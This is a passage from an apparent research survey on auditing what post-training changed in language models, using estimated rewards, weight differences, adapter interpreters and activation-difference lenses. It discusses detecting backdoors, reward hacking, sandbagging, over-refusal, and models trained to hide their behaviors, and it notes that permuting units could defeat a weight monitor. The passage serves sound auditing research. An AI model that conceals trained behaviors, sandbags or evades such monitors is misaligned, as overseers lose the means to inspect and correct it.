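The paper states that the label-free version had the smallest distance from the true reward, but in the reported numbers it had the largest, even though it was the best at detecting toxicity. This matters for an outsider, who would have toxicity labels only after guessing that the reward concerned toxicity.

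This may be because a tuned model doesn't always write the better response. If the true reward scores two responses about equally, requiring a wide gap between them makes the estimate less accurate. Patel and colleagues prove that their extra constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit the data, but this helps only if the true reward stays in the set.

The failure-aware reward did better in retraining. A 360M model trained on it produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for the standard estimate and 4% for the true reward. All the methods matched the true reward less closely when few pairs contrasted a toxic response with a non-toxic one. To get enough of these pairs, the researchers selected prompts that were already toxic, which they could do because they knew they were looking for toxicity.

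In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimated a probability distribution over possible reward functions instead of a single one. The distribution narrowed as they updated it with each of five batches of response pairs. A model trained on the average reward after the first batch exploited that reward's flaws, writing repetitive text that drifted off topic or ended abruptly. Training on estimates from later batches reduced toxicity about as well as training on the true reward.

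Recovering a known helpfulness reward was harder. Even with an 8-billion-parameter model, the estimate ranked the tuned model's response above the untuned model's only 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The distribution covers only rewards that are linear in a fixed set of text features, so it can become narrow around a wrong answer if the real reward isn't linear in those features.

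### Picking out the tuned model's response

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, tested a contrastive method on Llama-2-7B, tuned separately on five known reward models. It works as follows:

1. For each prompt, sample one response from the tuned model and four from the base model.
2. Have a separate network, with 98 million parameters, read the prompt and give each response a score.
3. Turn the five scores into probabilities with the softmax rule, and train the network to identify the tuned model's response.
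4. Use the trained network's score as the estimated reward.

The best possible guesser would weigh each response by how much more likely the tuned model is to write it than the base model, which is the exponential of the log-ratio. In the ideal case of the previous section, this recovers the reward gaps. Take the three responses A, B and C from that section, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and $\beta=1$. If one of the three came from the tuned model and the others from the base model, the chance that it was C is

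$$\frac{e^2}{e^0+e^1+e^2}\approx 0.67,$$

against 0.24 for B and 0.09 for A. A network that outputs the right odds has learned these gaps, up to scale. It needs only samples of text, so the method also works when an outsider can't see the models' probabilities. But like the log-ratio, its score will also reflect habits that the developer never rewarded.

The estimated and true rewards ranked responses similarly, with a Spearman correlation (1 for identical rankings) between 0.81 and 0.89 for the five reward models. The paper's introduction reports at least 0.89 for all five, but only one reached that. The two rewards agreed on which of two responses was better 84% to 88% of the time. Agreement was lowest for ArmoRM, which combines several objectives. This is only one case, but commercial developers also combine objectives.

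When Beigi and colleagues trained new models on the estimated rewards, GPT-4 preferred the new models' responses to the original tuned model's 46% to 49% of the time, so the two were nearly indistinguishable. Training directly with DPO, using the tuned model's responses as preferred and the base model's as rejected, did slightly better, at 49.6%. You can therefore copy a model's behavior closely without separately estimating its reward, so a good copy is limited evidence that the estimate is right.

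Unlike the toxicity studies, this method estimates the reward without labels for the property being investigated. Beigi and colleagues still had an advantage over most outsiders because they compared the tuned model with the exact checkpoint that RL started from.

### Breaking the reward into readable parts

A network that outputs a score doesn't explain what it is scoring. The last layer of Beigi and colleagues' network is linear, so they could train a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before it and write the reward as a sum:

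$$\hat R(x,y)=\sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y)+c,\qquad \omega_i=w^\top d_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of latent $i$ in the response, $d_i$ is its direction, and $w$ contains the weights of the last layer. Each term is one latent's contribution to the score. A language model names the latents.

They used this breakdown to look for reward hacking, where a model earns high scores through flaws in the reward without giving better answers. In a set of known hacked responses, they flagged every latent whose average contribution was more than two standard deviations above normal. For a reward that favored long answers, they flagged 22 latents, which they grouped into long-winded elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and list-like padding. For a reward that made the model too cautious, they flagged 19, covering refusal templates, hedging and safety phrases.

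The flagged latents' combined contribution detected hacked responses with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91. On the long answers, its AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.79 for a simple length-based rule. Retraining with a penalty on these latents cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the model still refused about 91% of harmful ones.

The method needs about 100 to 500 labeled examples of the hacking, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them takes some prior knowledge of what the hacking looks like. This qualifies their statement that the method found these patterns "without being told what to look for".

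Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, describe a reward in plain language. A language model reads responses from successive training checkpoints and proposes objectives, such as conciseness in summaries. Another model scores responses on each proposed objective. The method keeps the objective that best accounts for the part of the reward not yet explained, then repeats. The resulting lists captured more than 90% of the behavior of popular open reward models. In one safety case, the method revealed that training was also making the model more willing to discuss illegal acts. The method needs the true reward's scores and the intermediate checkpoints, so it is more useful to a developer than to an outsider.

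### Why log-ratios are sensitive to wording

An outsider who has both checkpoints could skip the separate network and use log-ratios as the reward. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of reward with an explicit reward model, which applies a linear layer to a language model's internal representation of a whole response. They trained both kinds from the same starting models on the same preference data, so they knew which responses each should favor.

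In the simplest experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both the explicit reward and the log-ratio learned to rank the original responses perfectly. When Razin and colleagues paraphrased the responses, the explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the log-ratio ranked only about 2% correctly, far worse than chance. An outsider who computed log-ratios for the paraphrases would conclude that the developer had rewarded disagreement.

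The reason is that raising one token's probability takes probability away from others that could have appeared in its place. If training favors an answer that begins with "Yes", the model may become less likely to begin with "Sure", though the two mean much the same. Razin and colleagues analyzed a single training step with the internal representations held fixed. If $h(y)$ is the representation of response $y$, the explicit reward of a new response $\bar y$ changes in proportion to

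$$\langle h(\bar y),\,h(y^+)-h(y^-)\rangle,$$

where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected training responses. The reward rises if the new response is represented more like the preferred one, whatever words it uses. The change in the log-ratio adds up similar terms for every pair of tokens, but each has a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. The coefficient is positive when the two tokens are the same, and can be negative when they differ, especially if either would have been likely in the other's place. For one-token responses, they prove that training never changes the gap in reward between two tokens that were absent from the training responses.

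On more realistic data, the gap depended on what had changed between training and testing. These are average accuracies for six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat examples | 75% | 65% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 67% | 60% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |
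| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97% | 97% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics benchmark | 99% | 52% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

Log-ratios did worse when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. They did as well or better when the subject changed, and Razin and colleagues don't explain why. The researchers do rule out the idea that log-ratios do badly because the model must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. They trained a model to recognize routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its log-ratios picked out the valid route 99% of the time, although the model couldn't produce a single valid route.

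An outsider can check for this problem by paraphrasing the responses and seeing whether the log-ratios keep the same order. Beigi and colleagues' separate network is closer to an explicit reward model, so it may generalize better to new wording, but their experiments did not include paraphrases.

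## What do weight differences show?

Subtracting one checkpoint's weights from the other's gives a result that contains everything that changed between the two. Unlike log-ratios and estimated rewards, it doesn't depend on which responses an outsider examines. But it consists of billions of numbers, most of them tiny, so the hard part is working out what they do.

### Breaking a difference into directions

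Most of a language model's weights are in matrices. A layer multiplies an activation $a$ by a matrix $W$ and passes on the result, $Wa$. Post-training changed the result for that activation by $\Delta W a$, where $\Delta W=W_{\mathrm{post}}-W_{\mathrm{base}}$.

*Singular value decomposition* (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each term measures how far the activation points along an input direction $v_i$, multiplies that by the *singular value* $\sigma_i$, and adds that much of an output direction $u_i$ to the result. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. By convention, the terms are ordered from largest singular value to smallest.

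Here is a difference matrix with only two directions, applied to the activation (2, 5):

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6\\0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are 3 and 0.1. The activation points mostly along the second direction, but nearly all the change in the output is along the first, because the matrix stretches that direction 30 times as much. If a real difference matrix also has a few large singular values, an outsider can study a handful of directions instead of millions of numbers.

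Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, consider a weight matrix that receives the same input $v$ at every training step. Each gradient step adds some output vector times $v^\top$, so the total change has only one nonzero singular value, however many steps there are. A *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when a secret trigger is in the prompt, comes fairly close to this case because the same trigger recurs throughout the training examples. Broad post-training uses far more varied examples, so its changes may be much less concentrated in a few singular values.

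Many research models are fine-tuned with a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA), which restricts the weight change to a few directions. The base weights stay fixed, and training learns $\Delta W$ as the product of two thin matrices. This limits the *rank* of $\Delta W$, which is its number of nonzero singular values. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the resulting difference has at most 16 directions.

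### Flagging unusual inputs

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, uses two matrices from each layer, the output projection of the attention block and the down-projection of the feed-forward block. Both write directly into the vector that the model carries from layer to layer. For each matrix, WeightWatch subtracts the base model's version and keeps the 20 output directions with the largest singular values, for a total of 40 per layer.

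The outsider then runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For every token, WeightWatch computes the cosine similarity between the activation and each direction, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The lowest and highest similarities seen so far form the normal range for that direction. If any token in a new input has a similarity outside any range by more than a small margin, WeightWatch flags the input and widens that range to include the new value.

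False alarms become rarer as the ranges cover more normal inputs. After $n-1$ normal inputs, the next one has a $2/n$ chance of setting a new low or high along a given direction. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm on that input is at most about $2t/n$, which is 2% for 1,000 directions and 100,000 inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. They set the ranges with a mix of two public chat collections and measured false alarms on conversations they had held back:

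| Fine-tuning | Trigger | Triggered inputs flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Several words together | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of several words | 67% | 0.24% |
| All weights | One word | 99% | 0.97% |
| All weights | Two words together | 56% | 1.04% |
| All weights | Either of two words | 73% | 1.04% |
| RL with poisoned feedback | One word | 99.8% | 0.70% |

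The LoRA result was probably weak because the triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chats, so the normal ranges already covered them. Zhong and Raghunathan retrained the model with rarer triggers and describe the result as much better, but the share of inputs WeightWatch flagged rose only from 67% to 70%. The share it flagged before the model began its reply rose more, from 27% to 53%.

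Results for full fine-tuning varied widely from checkpoint to checkpoint. For one model with a two-word trigger, WeightWatch flagged 79% of triggered inputs at step 300, 17% at step 400 and 41% at step 500. The averages in the table include checkpoints from steps 100 and 200, although the backdoors took hold only around step 250. Without those early checkpoints, the average rises from 56% to 72% when the trigger is two words together and from 73% to 80% when it is either of two words. Backdoors are still harder to detect after full fine-tuning, but the difference is smaller than in the table.

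Rank is a plausible explanation. If an adapter's rank is 20 or less, the top 20 directions contain its whole effect on a matrix. Full fine-tuning can spread its changes over thousands of directions, and the one that responds to the trigger may rank below the top 20. Zhong and Raghunathan did not test this.

WeightWatch was also tested on three models that developers had trained to forget something. It flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of harmful requests in a model trained to respond to them with nonsense. In a model trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36% of questions on those subjects. False alarms stayed below 2%. The Harry Potter flags suggest that the training concerned the books, but not whether it taught the model about them or made it forget them.

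The method also flags a behavior only if an input sets it off. An outsider who doesn't know what to look for can read the conversations with the most extreme similarities, as Zhong and Raghunathan did for the released models OLMo, Qwen and Llama, but this won't reveal a backdoor if none of those conversations contains its trigger.

### Searching for text that would cause the same change

An outsider can also ask what training text would have changed the base model's weights into the post-trained model's. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the outsider has both checkpoints and knows the loss function, the number of training steps and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). Its method, SELECT, searches a large pool of public text.

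The post-trained model first labels each text in the pool. SELECT computes which way a training step on each text would move the weights, at the base model and at several points on a straight line from the base model to the post-trained one. To save computation, it uses only the last layer and compresses the gradients. It then picks texts one at a time so that their combined step points as closely as possible toward the post-trained model.

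The combined step matters because the best individual matches tend to be near-duplicates. Suppose the weights changed by (1, 1), and that training on texts A, B and C would move them by (3, 1), (3, 0.9) and (0, 2). A and B each match the change better than C does, with cosine similarities of 0.89, 0.88 and 0.71. But A and B together give (6, 1.9), which is no better than A alone, while A and C give (3, 3), a perfect match. (The formula in the paper simply adds up a score for each text, which would favor A and B. The method must compare directions in some way for its greedy search to do anything different.)

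In the main test, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on 10,000 news articles labeled by subject. SELECT chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none from the real training data. A model trained on those passages classified news with 80% accuracy. Accuracy was 66% with randomly chosen passages and 88% for the original model, so the selected text closed nearly two-thirds of the gap.

The selected text was much less similar to the real data in content. Morris and colleagues converted each sentence to a vector that represents its meaning, then measured the distance between the two sets of text. The distance was 1.11 for random passages and 1.07 for the passages SELECT chose. It fell to about 0.69 when they replaced all the selected passages with real training examples, so SELECT had closed only about a tenth of the gap between random passages and real data.

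Morris and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama 3.2 3B, which they fine-tuned on web documents. Training on selected text gave a *perplexity* (lower when a model predicts text better) of 2.30, against 3.31 for random text and 2.01 for the original model. The distance between selected and real data barely changed, from 1.331 to 1.329. They suggest that the pool already resembled the real data. For the smaller 1B model, SELECT reached a perplexity of 2.61, only slightly better than the 2.63 from choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity.

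Knowing the optimizer mattered less than Morris and colleagues had assumed. They tried every pairing of three optimizers for the original training and the retraining, and SELECT beat random choice each time. The choice of pool mattered more. When the goal was to imitate the news classifier, Wikipedia passages gave 79% accuracy and Rotten Tomatoes movie reviews only 36%. The researchers also picked the best retrained model using a validation set, and an outsider might not have one.

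If SELECT returns Wikipedia passages about finance, the developer may never have used Wikipedia, and the passages may resemble the real data only in their effect on the weights. The method also assumes that the model learned by imitating text. Given checkpoints from before and after an RL stage, it would still return a list of texts, even though the developer trained the model with a reward.

### Training a model to describe the difference

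A person can't read a weight difference, but researchers can fine-tune thousands of models in known ways and use them to train another model to describe the changes. The simplest version only sorts adapters into known categories. Even this takes care, because doubling one of an adapter's two thin matrices and halving the other changes the stored matrices but not $\Delta W$. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) uses SVD to put every adapter into one standard form, then trains a network to classify what the adapter does and predict how well it performs, without running the model.

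In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) aimed to describe weight differences in words. They made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which made a model express enthusiasm for one topic, such as basketball, only after a secret code. They then trained one more adapter, the interpreter, so that a fine-tuned model with it attached would name the hidden topic when asked what topic it had been trained on.

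On 100 held-out topics, the interpreter for Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 on a 1-to-5 scale graded by a language model. Without the interpreter, the models scored 1.21 on the same question. A second interpreter, which learned to give the headline that summed up 100 training stories, scored 4.22 on new headlines. Both interpreters learned from low-rank adapters, but the topic interpreter also worked on models with all their weights fine-tuned, very well for Gemma3-4B and less well for Qwen3-4B.

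Neither interpreter worked on the other's task. The topic interpreter scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline interpreter scored 1.22 on topics, about what the models scored with no interpreter. Goel and colleagues also trained interpreters to report the secret code, but these got 0 out of 100 right for each of five models. They suspect that finding a trigger is harder because the interpreter must work backwards from the circuit that recognizes the trigger, whereas naming the topic only requires setting off the behavior.

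Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, scaled this up to Llama 3.3 70B, with about 600 training models and a much wider range of behaviors. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviors and were trained not to confess them. An auditing agent using the interpreter made ten guesses about each model's behavior, and at least one was right 59% of the time. The next-best tool reached 53%.

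In one of their tests, the interpreter revealed some of a model's trained behaviors but not the objective behind them. The model had been trained to exploit 52 known biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Over 100 questions, its answers disclosed 16 of the biases with the interpreter and 2 without it. None of the answers mentioned the goal that connected the biases, which was to get high scores from reward models.

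The interpreter also tended to report behaviors it had been trained to describe, even in models that didn't have them. In a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, 33% of its answers about two real sandbaggers mentioned sandbagging, but so did 16% of its answers about models with other hidden behaviors. An outsider who gets one report of sandbagging about a released model can't tell from it whether the model sandbags.

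Memorization may be part of the problem. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found that an interpreter quickly memorized its training models and then got slightly worse on AuditBench as training continued. Adding averages of two fine-tuned models' weights to the training set, each with a description that covered both models, raised the rate of correct descriptions by 4.7 percentage points. The averaged models also helped on 90 more realistic language tasks, such as translation, where the test models were new but the task descriptions had appeared in training.

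All these interpreters run inside the fine-tuned model, so it's unclear how much they read the weights and how much they get the model to describe its own activations. *LoRAcles* (2026) presents a separate language model that takes an adapter's weights as input and answers questions about them. It was trained on up to 100,000 adapters, each fine-tuned on a few documents. It beat earlier tools on AuditBench and could describe some changes from full fine-tuning, but it hallucinates and detects only the most prominent changes.

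Small technical choices can determine whether such a reader works. It receives the weight difference as a series of vectors, one for each direction. According to the model card *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, an early version scored 0% on AuditBench because the lengths of these vectors varied 32-fold between adapters of different rank. With consistent lengths, the score peaked at 48%, where a match in any of six answers counted as a success. The card also reports that grading against loose paraphrases of the true behavior inflates scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

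*From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of recovering instructions from an adapter: reading its weights and running it. The adapters encoded "skills", documents that tell a model how to do a kind of task. One network used the weights alone to pick the right document out of 237 for all 37 test skills. A text generator given an encoding of the weights recovered 22.7% of the key instructions, but it recovered 22.5% when given the wrong adapter, so it was mostly producing plausible generic advice. A generator attached to the running model recovered 39% to 44%, and under 2% with the wrong adapter.

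Those better results came mainly from adapters that had memorized the document's text. When an adapter had learned only from answers that followed the document, trained writers recovered 1% to 2% of the instructions. Ordinary post-training is closer to this case, because developers mostly train on good answers and rewards instead of having the model memorize their guidelines.

### When subtraction misleads

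Every method that subtracts weights needs a base model with the same layout. Suppose two hidden units have weights of 5 and 1, and someone swaps the units throughout the network. The model behaves the same, but subtraction gives −4 and 4. Zhong and Raghunathan note that a developer could use this trick to defeat WeightWatch, though the suspiciously large difference would reveal it. Changes in compression, like those between the released versions of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, are a more ordinary problem. Trained interpreters depend even more on the base model, since researchers have to make a new collection of fine-tuned models for each base model.

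Detection without the base model is possible but so far unreliable. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied SVD to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to detect backdoors from raw weights. It detected 94% of one kind of backdoor and wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, but the networks it examined had only about 2,000 weights.

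A large singular value also doesn't guarantee that a direction is important. In the two-dimensional example, an activation of (0.1, 5) would give (0.3, 0.5), so the weak direction would contribute more. The effect of a change depends on which activations reach it and on how later layers use the result. If a developer trained a model heavily on formatting and lightly on flattery, the top directions might all concern formatting.

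Someone who suspects flattery can look for it in a model's weights. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning one copy of a model toward a trait and another toward its opposite, then subtracting their weights to get a direction for that trait. Preliminary evidence suggests that such directions can reveal a worrying trait as it emerges in training, without any prompt that brings it out.

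Swadha and colleagues ran a small test of whether the top directions identify what is distinctive about a fine-tune. They trained one adapter to play a text-based household game, and another to play the same game but type "inventory" just before the winning move. The second adapter followed this rule in 87% of test games. When they converted the top directions of its weight difference into words, "inventory" came first. It also came first for the adapter that had never learned the rule, as did most of the game's other commands. The difference in activations was more specific. After they subtracted what the game-playing adapters had in common, "inventory" ranked first at one layer for the adapter with the rule, and 447th and 5,113th for the two others they tested. They chose that layer after seeing the results.

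## What do average activation differences show?

Changes to a model's weights affect its behavior only through its activations, so an outsider can look for the effects of training in those activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on text unrelated to the training. For example, a model trained on false advice about cakes has cake-related activations while it processes the opening words of a random web page. The paper's method for reading these shifts, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), worked on nearly all the narrowly trained models tested but found almost nothing on ordinary chat models.

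### Turning a difference into words

The lens starts with a *reference corpus*, here 10,000 samples of general web text. The outsider runs the start of each text through both models, records the activations in the middle layer, and averages the difference separately at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(h_j^{\mathrm{post}}(x_n)-h_j^{\mathrm{base}}(x_n)\Big).$$

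Here $h_j(x_n)$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $x_n$, and $N$ is 10,000. Averaging keeps the shift that occurs on every text and removes whatever depends on the particular text. For example, if the differences on three texts were (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), the average would be (2, 0).

The result is five vectors, which the outsider can translate into words in two ways. The *logit lens* converts each vector into token scores as if it came from the model's last layer. With *Patchscope*, the outsider gives the fine-tuned model a prompt with a repeating pattern, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. At the question mark, the outsider replaces the middle-layer activation with a scaled copy of the average-difference vector. If the model continues the pattern, it will tend to produce a word for whatever the vector represents.

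Patchscope gave the clearer results, but words from the prompt can leak into its output, so Minder and colleagues used three different prompts and kept only tokens that ranked high for all of them. The results also depend on the scale, so they tried 30 values and had a language model choose the one that gave the largest set of related words. When they repeated this step with other language models, the choices were only moderately consistent.

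Finally, the outsider can *steer* the fine-tuned model by adding the average difference to its activations at every token while it writes. The researchers used the largest scale at which the text stayed coherent. They asked a model that had learned a preference for cats for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and with steering it wrote about "cozy cat coffee". Patchscope's ten highest-ranked tokens for that model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". A model trained on risky financial advice responded to the same request by talking about high-growth stocks and doubling your money. Steering exaggerates what training added, so these answers give clues to the training data but don't show how the models normally behave.

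### The test on 33 models

Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 model organisms from four families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters:

- Twenty had learned one of five sets of false facts from synthetic documents, on subjects such as cake baking, Roman concrete and a Kansas vote on abortion.
- Six had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports, and showed emergent misalignment.
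- Six had learned to give hints about a secret word without revealing it.
- One had learned to love cats through subliminal learning, from training data that consisted of lists of numbers.

At the most informative of the five positions, a language model judged between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens relevant to the training. Two other judges were stricter, but all three rated the tokens from the activation difference far more relevant than tokens from either model's own average activations.

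The researchers then gave the results to an auditing agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. The agent received the tokens for all five positions, plus a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 ordinary requests. It could also send a few prompts to both models. A second agent, which had no results from the lens, received normal answers to the same 20 requests and could send up to 50 prompts. A language model given the correct answer graded each agent's description from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the grades over five runs.

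| Agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| With the lens, no interactions | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens, 5 interactions | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens, 50 interactions | 39% | 1% |

The lens helped a great deal, since an agent that had it and never queried the models did better than one without it that could query them 50 times. The 1% figure is odd, because one model out of 33 would be 3%, but it may be a share of individual runs. The paper's claim that the lens makes agents over 30 times better at identifying specific details depends on this figure, so the exact ratio isn't reliable.

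The advantage held up when the researchers changed the agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5. A weaker version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before answering got a grade of 2 or more for 97% of the models when it had the lens and five interactions, but for only 12% when it had 50 interactions and no lens. Agents without the lens did well on the secret-word models, which openly discussed the game when asked.

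### What a grade of 2 establishes

An agent could earn a grade of 2 by naming a rough topic, although Minder and colleagues describe that grade as identifying the "broad finetuning objective". In an example from the grading instructions, "business strategy" would be enough for a model trained on documents about why productivity rose at Mercedes. For a model trained on bad medical advice, an agent could get a 2 by saying that the training was about medicine, without noticing that the advice was bad. If the secret word were "ocean", a guess about surfing and open water would be enough.

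Higher grades required more, but for models trained on false facts, an agent could earn a 4 by stating just a tenth of the key facts exactly. The cake model had seven key facts, including that cakes should bake at 450°F and that the butter should come straight from the freezer, so one exact fact was enough. An agent could even get a 5 without noticing that the facts were false. In one example, an agent got a 3 for describing a cake model's training as technical culinary instruction with scientific terminology. Someone with that description would know to ask the model about baking, but not which of its recipes to distrust.

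To score a 4 on models trained on harmful advice, the agent had to name the topic and recognize that the training was unsafe, which is closer to a claim about behavior. Using only the lens, the agent reliably detected harmful training data or strange behavior in three of these six models.

The 91% therefore mainly measures success at finding topics. The agents never had to determine how the training worked, and all 33 models had learned by imitating text. The experiment gives no evidence about whether the lens can help identify a reward.

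### Why unrelated text reveals the training

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the next token slightly better by representing "cake" whatever the input. Nothing in the training data penalizes this, so the model also does it on web pages about other topics.

This explanation makes two predictions. Removing the trace should make the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and better at predicting unrelated text. To test them, the researchers ran both models on the same text and replaced one component of the fine-tuned model's activation with the base model's:

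$$\tilde h=P\,h^{\mathrm{base}}+(I-P)\,h^{\mathrm{post}},\qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}.$$

The matrix $P$ picks out the part of an activation that lies along the average difference. If that difference points along the first coordinate, and the activations are (1, 3) in the base model and (5, 2) in the fine-tuned one, then replacing this part of the fine-tuned activation with the base model's gives (1, 2).

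Any replacement might disturb the model, so the researchers repeated the procedure with 64 other directions for comparison. Each direction was the difference between the base model's activations at two random tokens of chat text. These replacements usually had little effect.

On the fine-tuning data, removing the trace made prediction clearly worse for all three models, as expected if the explanation is right. On unrelated text, prediction improved for the Qwen and Llama models but got slightly worse for Gemma 3 1B, by about as much as with the comparison directions. Fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far from the base model's that replacing almost any component made prediction somewhat worse. This might have hidden an improvement, or there might have been none. The expected improvement on unrelated text therefore appeared in two models, and the Gemma result is inconclusive.

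The researchers ran this test only on models taught false facts. Overfitting to a shared theme is a less obvious explanation for the cat-loving model, because its training data contained only numbers. The numbers have no visible theme, though they might share a hidden statistical pattern.

The trace doesn't depend on low-rank adapters. Most of the 33 models were trained with them, but when the researchers retrained three models with all weights adjustable, the trace was slightly stronger. In the fully fine-tuned Gemma model, it was so strong that cake-related and other relevant words appeared in the model's average activations even without subtracting the base model's.

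### Mixing in other text

If the trace comes from a theme that all the examples share, adding examples without that theme should weaken the trace. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents fixed and added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. One ordinary sample for every ten documents weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2 in any setting. With twice as much ordinary text, steering produced little that resembled the fine-tuning data, though a few relevant tokens remained for Qwen. *Diff Mining* also found that the lens did worse as the share of unrelated text rose.

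A weaker trace could mean that the model learned less. To check, the researchers measured how firmly each model held the false facts, using multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and comparisons between a true and a false account. For Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition of web text removed the trace but also reduced the model's belief in the false facts. Qwen and Gemma lost much less of what they had learned. A model can therefore learn most of what its developer intended and leave a much fainter trace for an outsider to find. Training on fewer synthetic documents also weakened the trace, but again reduced how much the models learned.

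The models with emergent misalignment gave a similar result. Adding unrelated chats to the harmful advice weakened the trace, and the models still behaved badly. Agents with the lens continued to do better than agents without it, so some of the trace remained.

In a later study, *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about how reliably mixing works. They trained 61 small models to each show one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, however they had learned it. One of their tools was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations or activation differences.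 *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained such oracles on about a million examples from an original model, then applied them to fine-tuned versions of that model without training the oracles further.

Mixing quirk data with an equal amount of unrelated data made the oracle substantially less accurate in two of eight comparisons, made it substantially more accurate in two, and made little difference in four. The two studies may disagree because Szablewski and colleagues matched the strength of the behavior, while Minder and colleagues let it vary. Some of the original drop may therefore reflect weaker learning, though weaker learning can't easily explain why the trace faded so much in Qwen and Gemma. The studies also used different tools to read the differences, and the later one had too few usable steering results to resolve the disagreement.

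### Ordinary post-training

A commercial assistant's training data is far more varied than any of these mixtures. Minder and colleagues applied the lens to the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. Neither the tokens nor the steered answers clearly stood out from the baselines. The one exception was seven Chinese tokens at a single position for Qwen, with meanings such as "on this basis" and "under the condition". These might come from Qwen's chat data, but nobody can check without seeing it.

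The measurements may explain part of this failure. Unlike training on cakes, training to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests has no vocabulary of its own, so it's unclear which tokens should count as relevant. The researchers also lacked the real training data, so they compared the steered answers with a public chat dataset. They didn't give the results for these chat models to an agent, which might have noticed something the scores didn't capture.

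A deeper problem is that the lens averages over text unrelated to the behavior. Suppose post-training teaches a model to flatter users who describe their plans. The start of a web page about plumbing contains no user describing a plan, so the model's activations there might not change, even if its answers to users change a lot. Narrowly trained models are an exception because their training shifts activations on almost all text.

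Using chats as the reference corpus hasn't been enough to solve this so far. For their steering tests, Szablewski and colleagues computed average differences from 10,000 chat exchanges. They also trained some models more realistically, by repeating the preference-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, whose training data is public, with quirk examples built into the original dataset. Nearly every quirk was hardest or second hardest to detect in these models, both by steering and with the activation oracle. The oracle identified the quirk about 11% of the time in these models, compared with 41% across all the directly trained models.

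Even this setup may make the task too easy, since each model had a single quirk, planted in only one training stage. Quirks were also harder to find when a fresh model learned them by imitating the answers of a model that already had them. In that case, the oracle's accuracy averaged 16%. The researchers suggest that the original training data has an unnatural style that makes a quirk easy to spot, and that a model trained on ordinary-looking answers doesn't pick up this style. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so quirks in many released models may be similarly hard to find.

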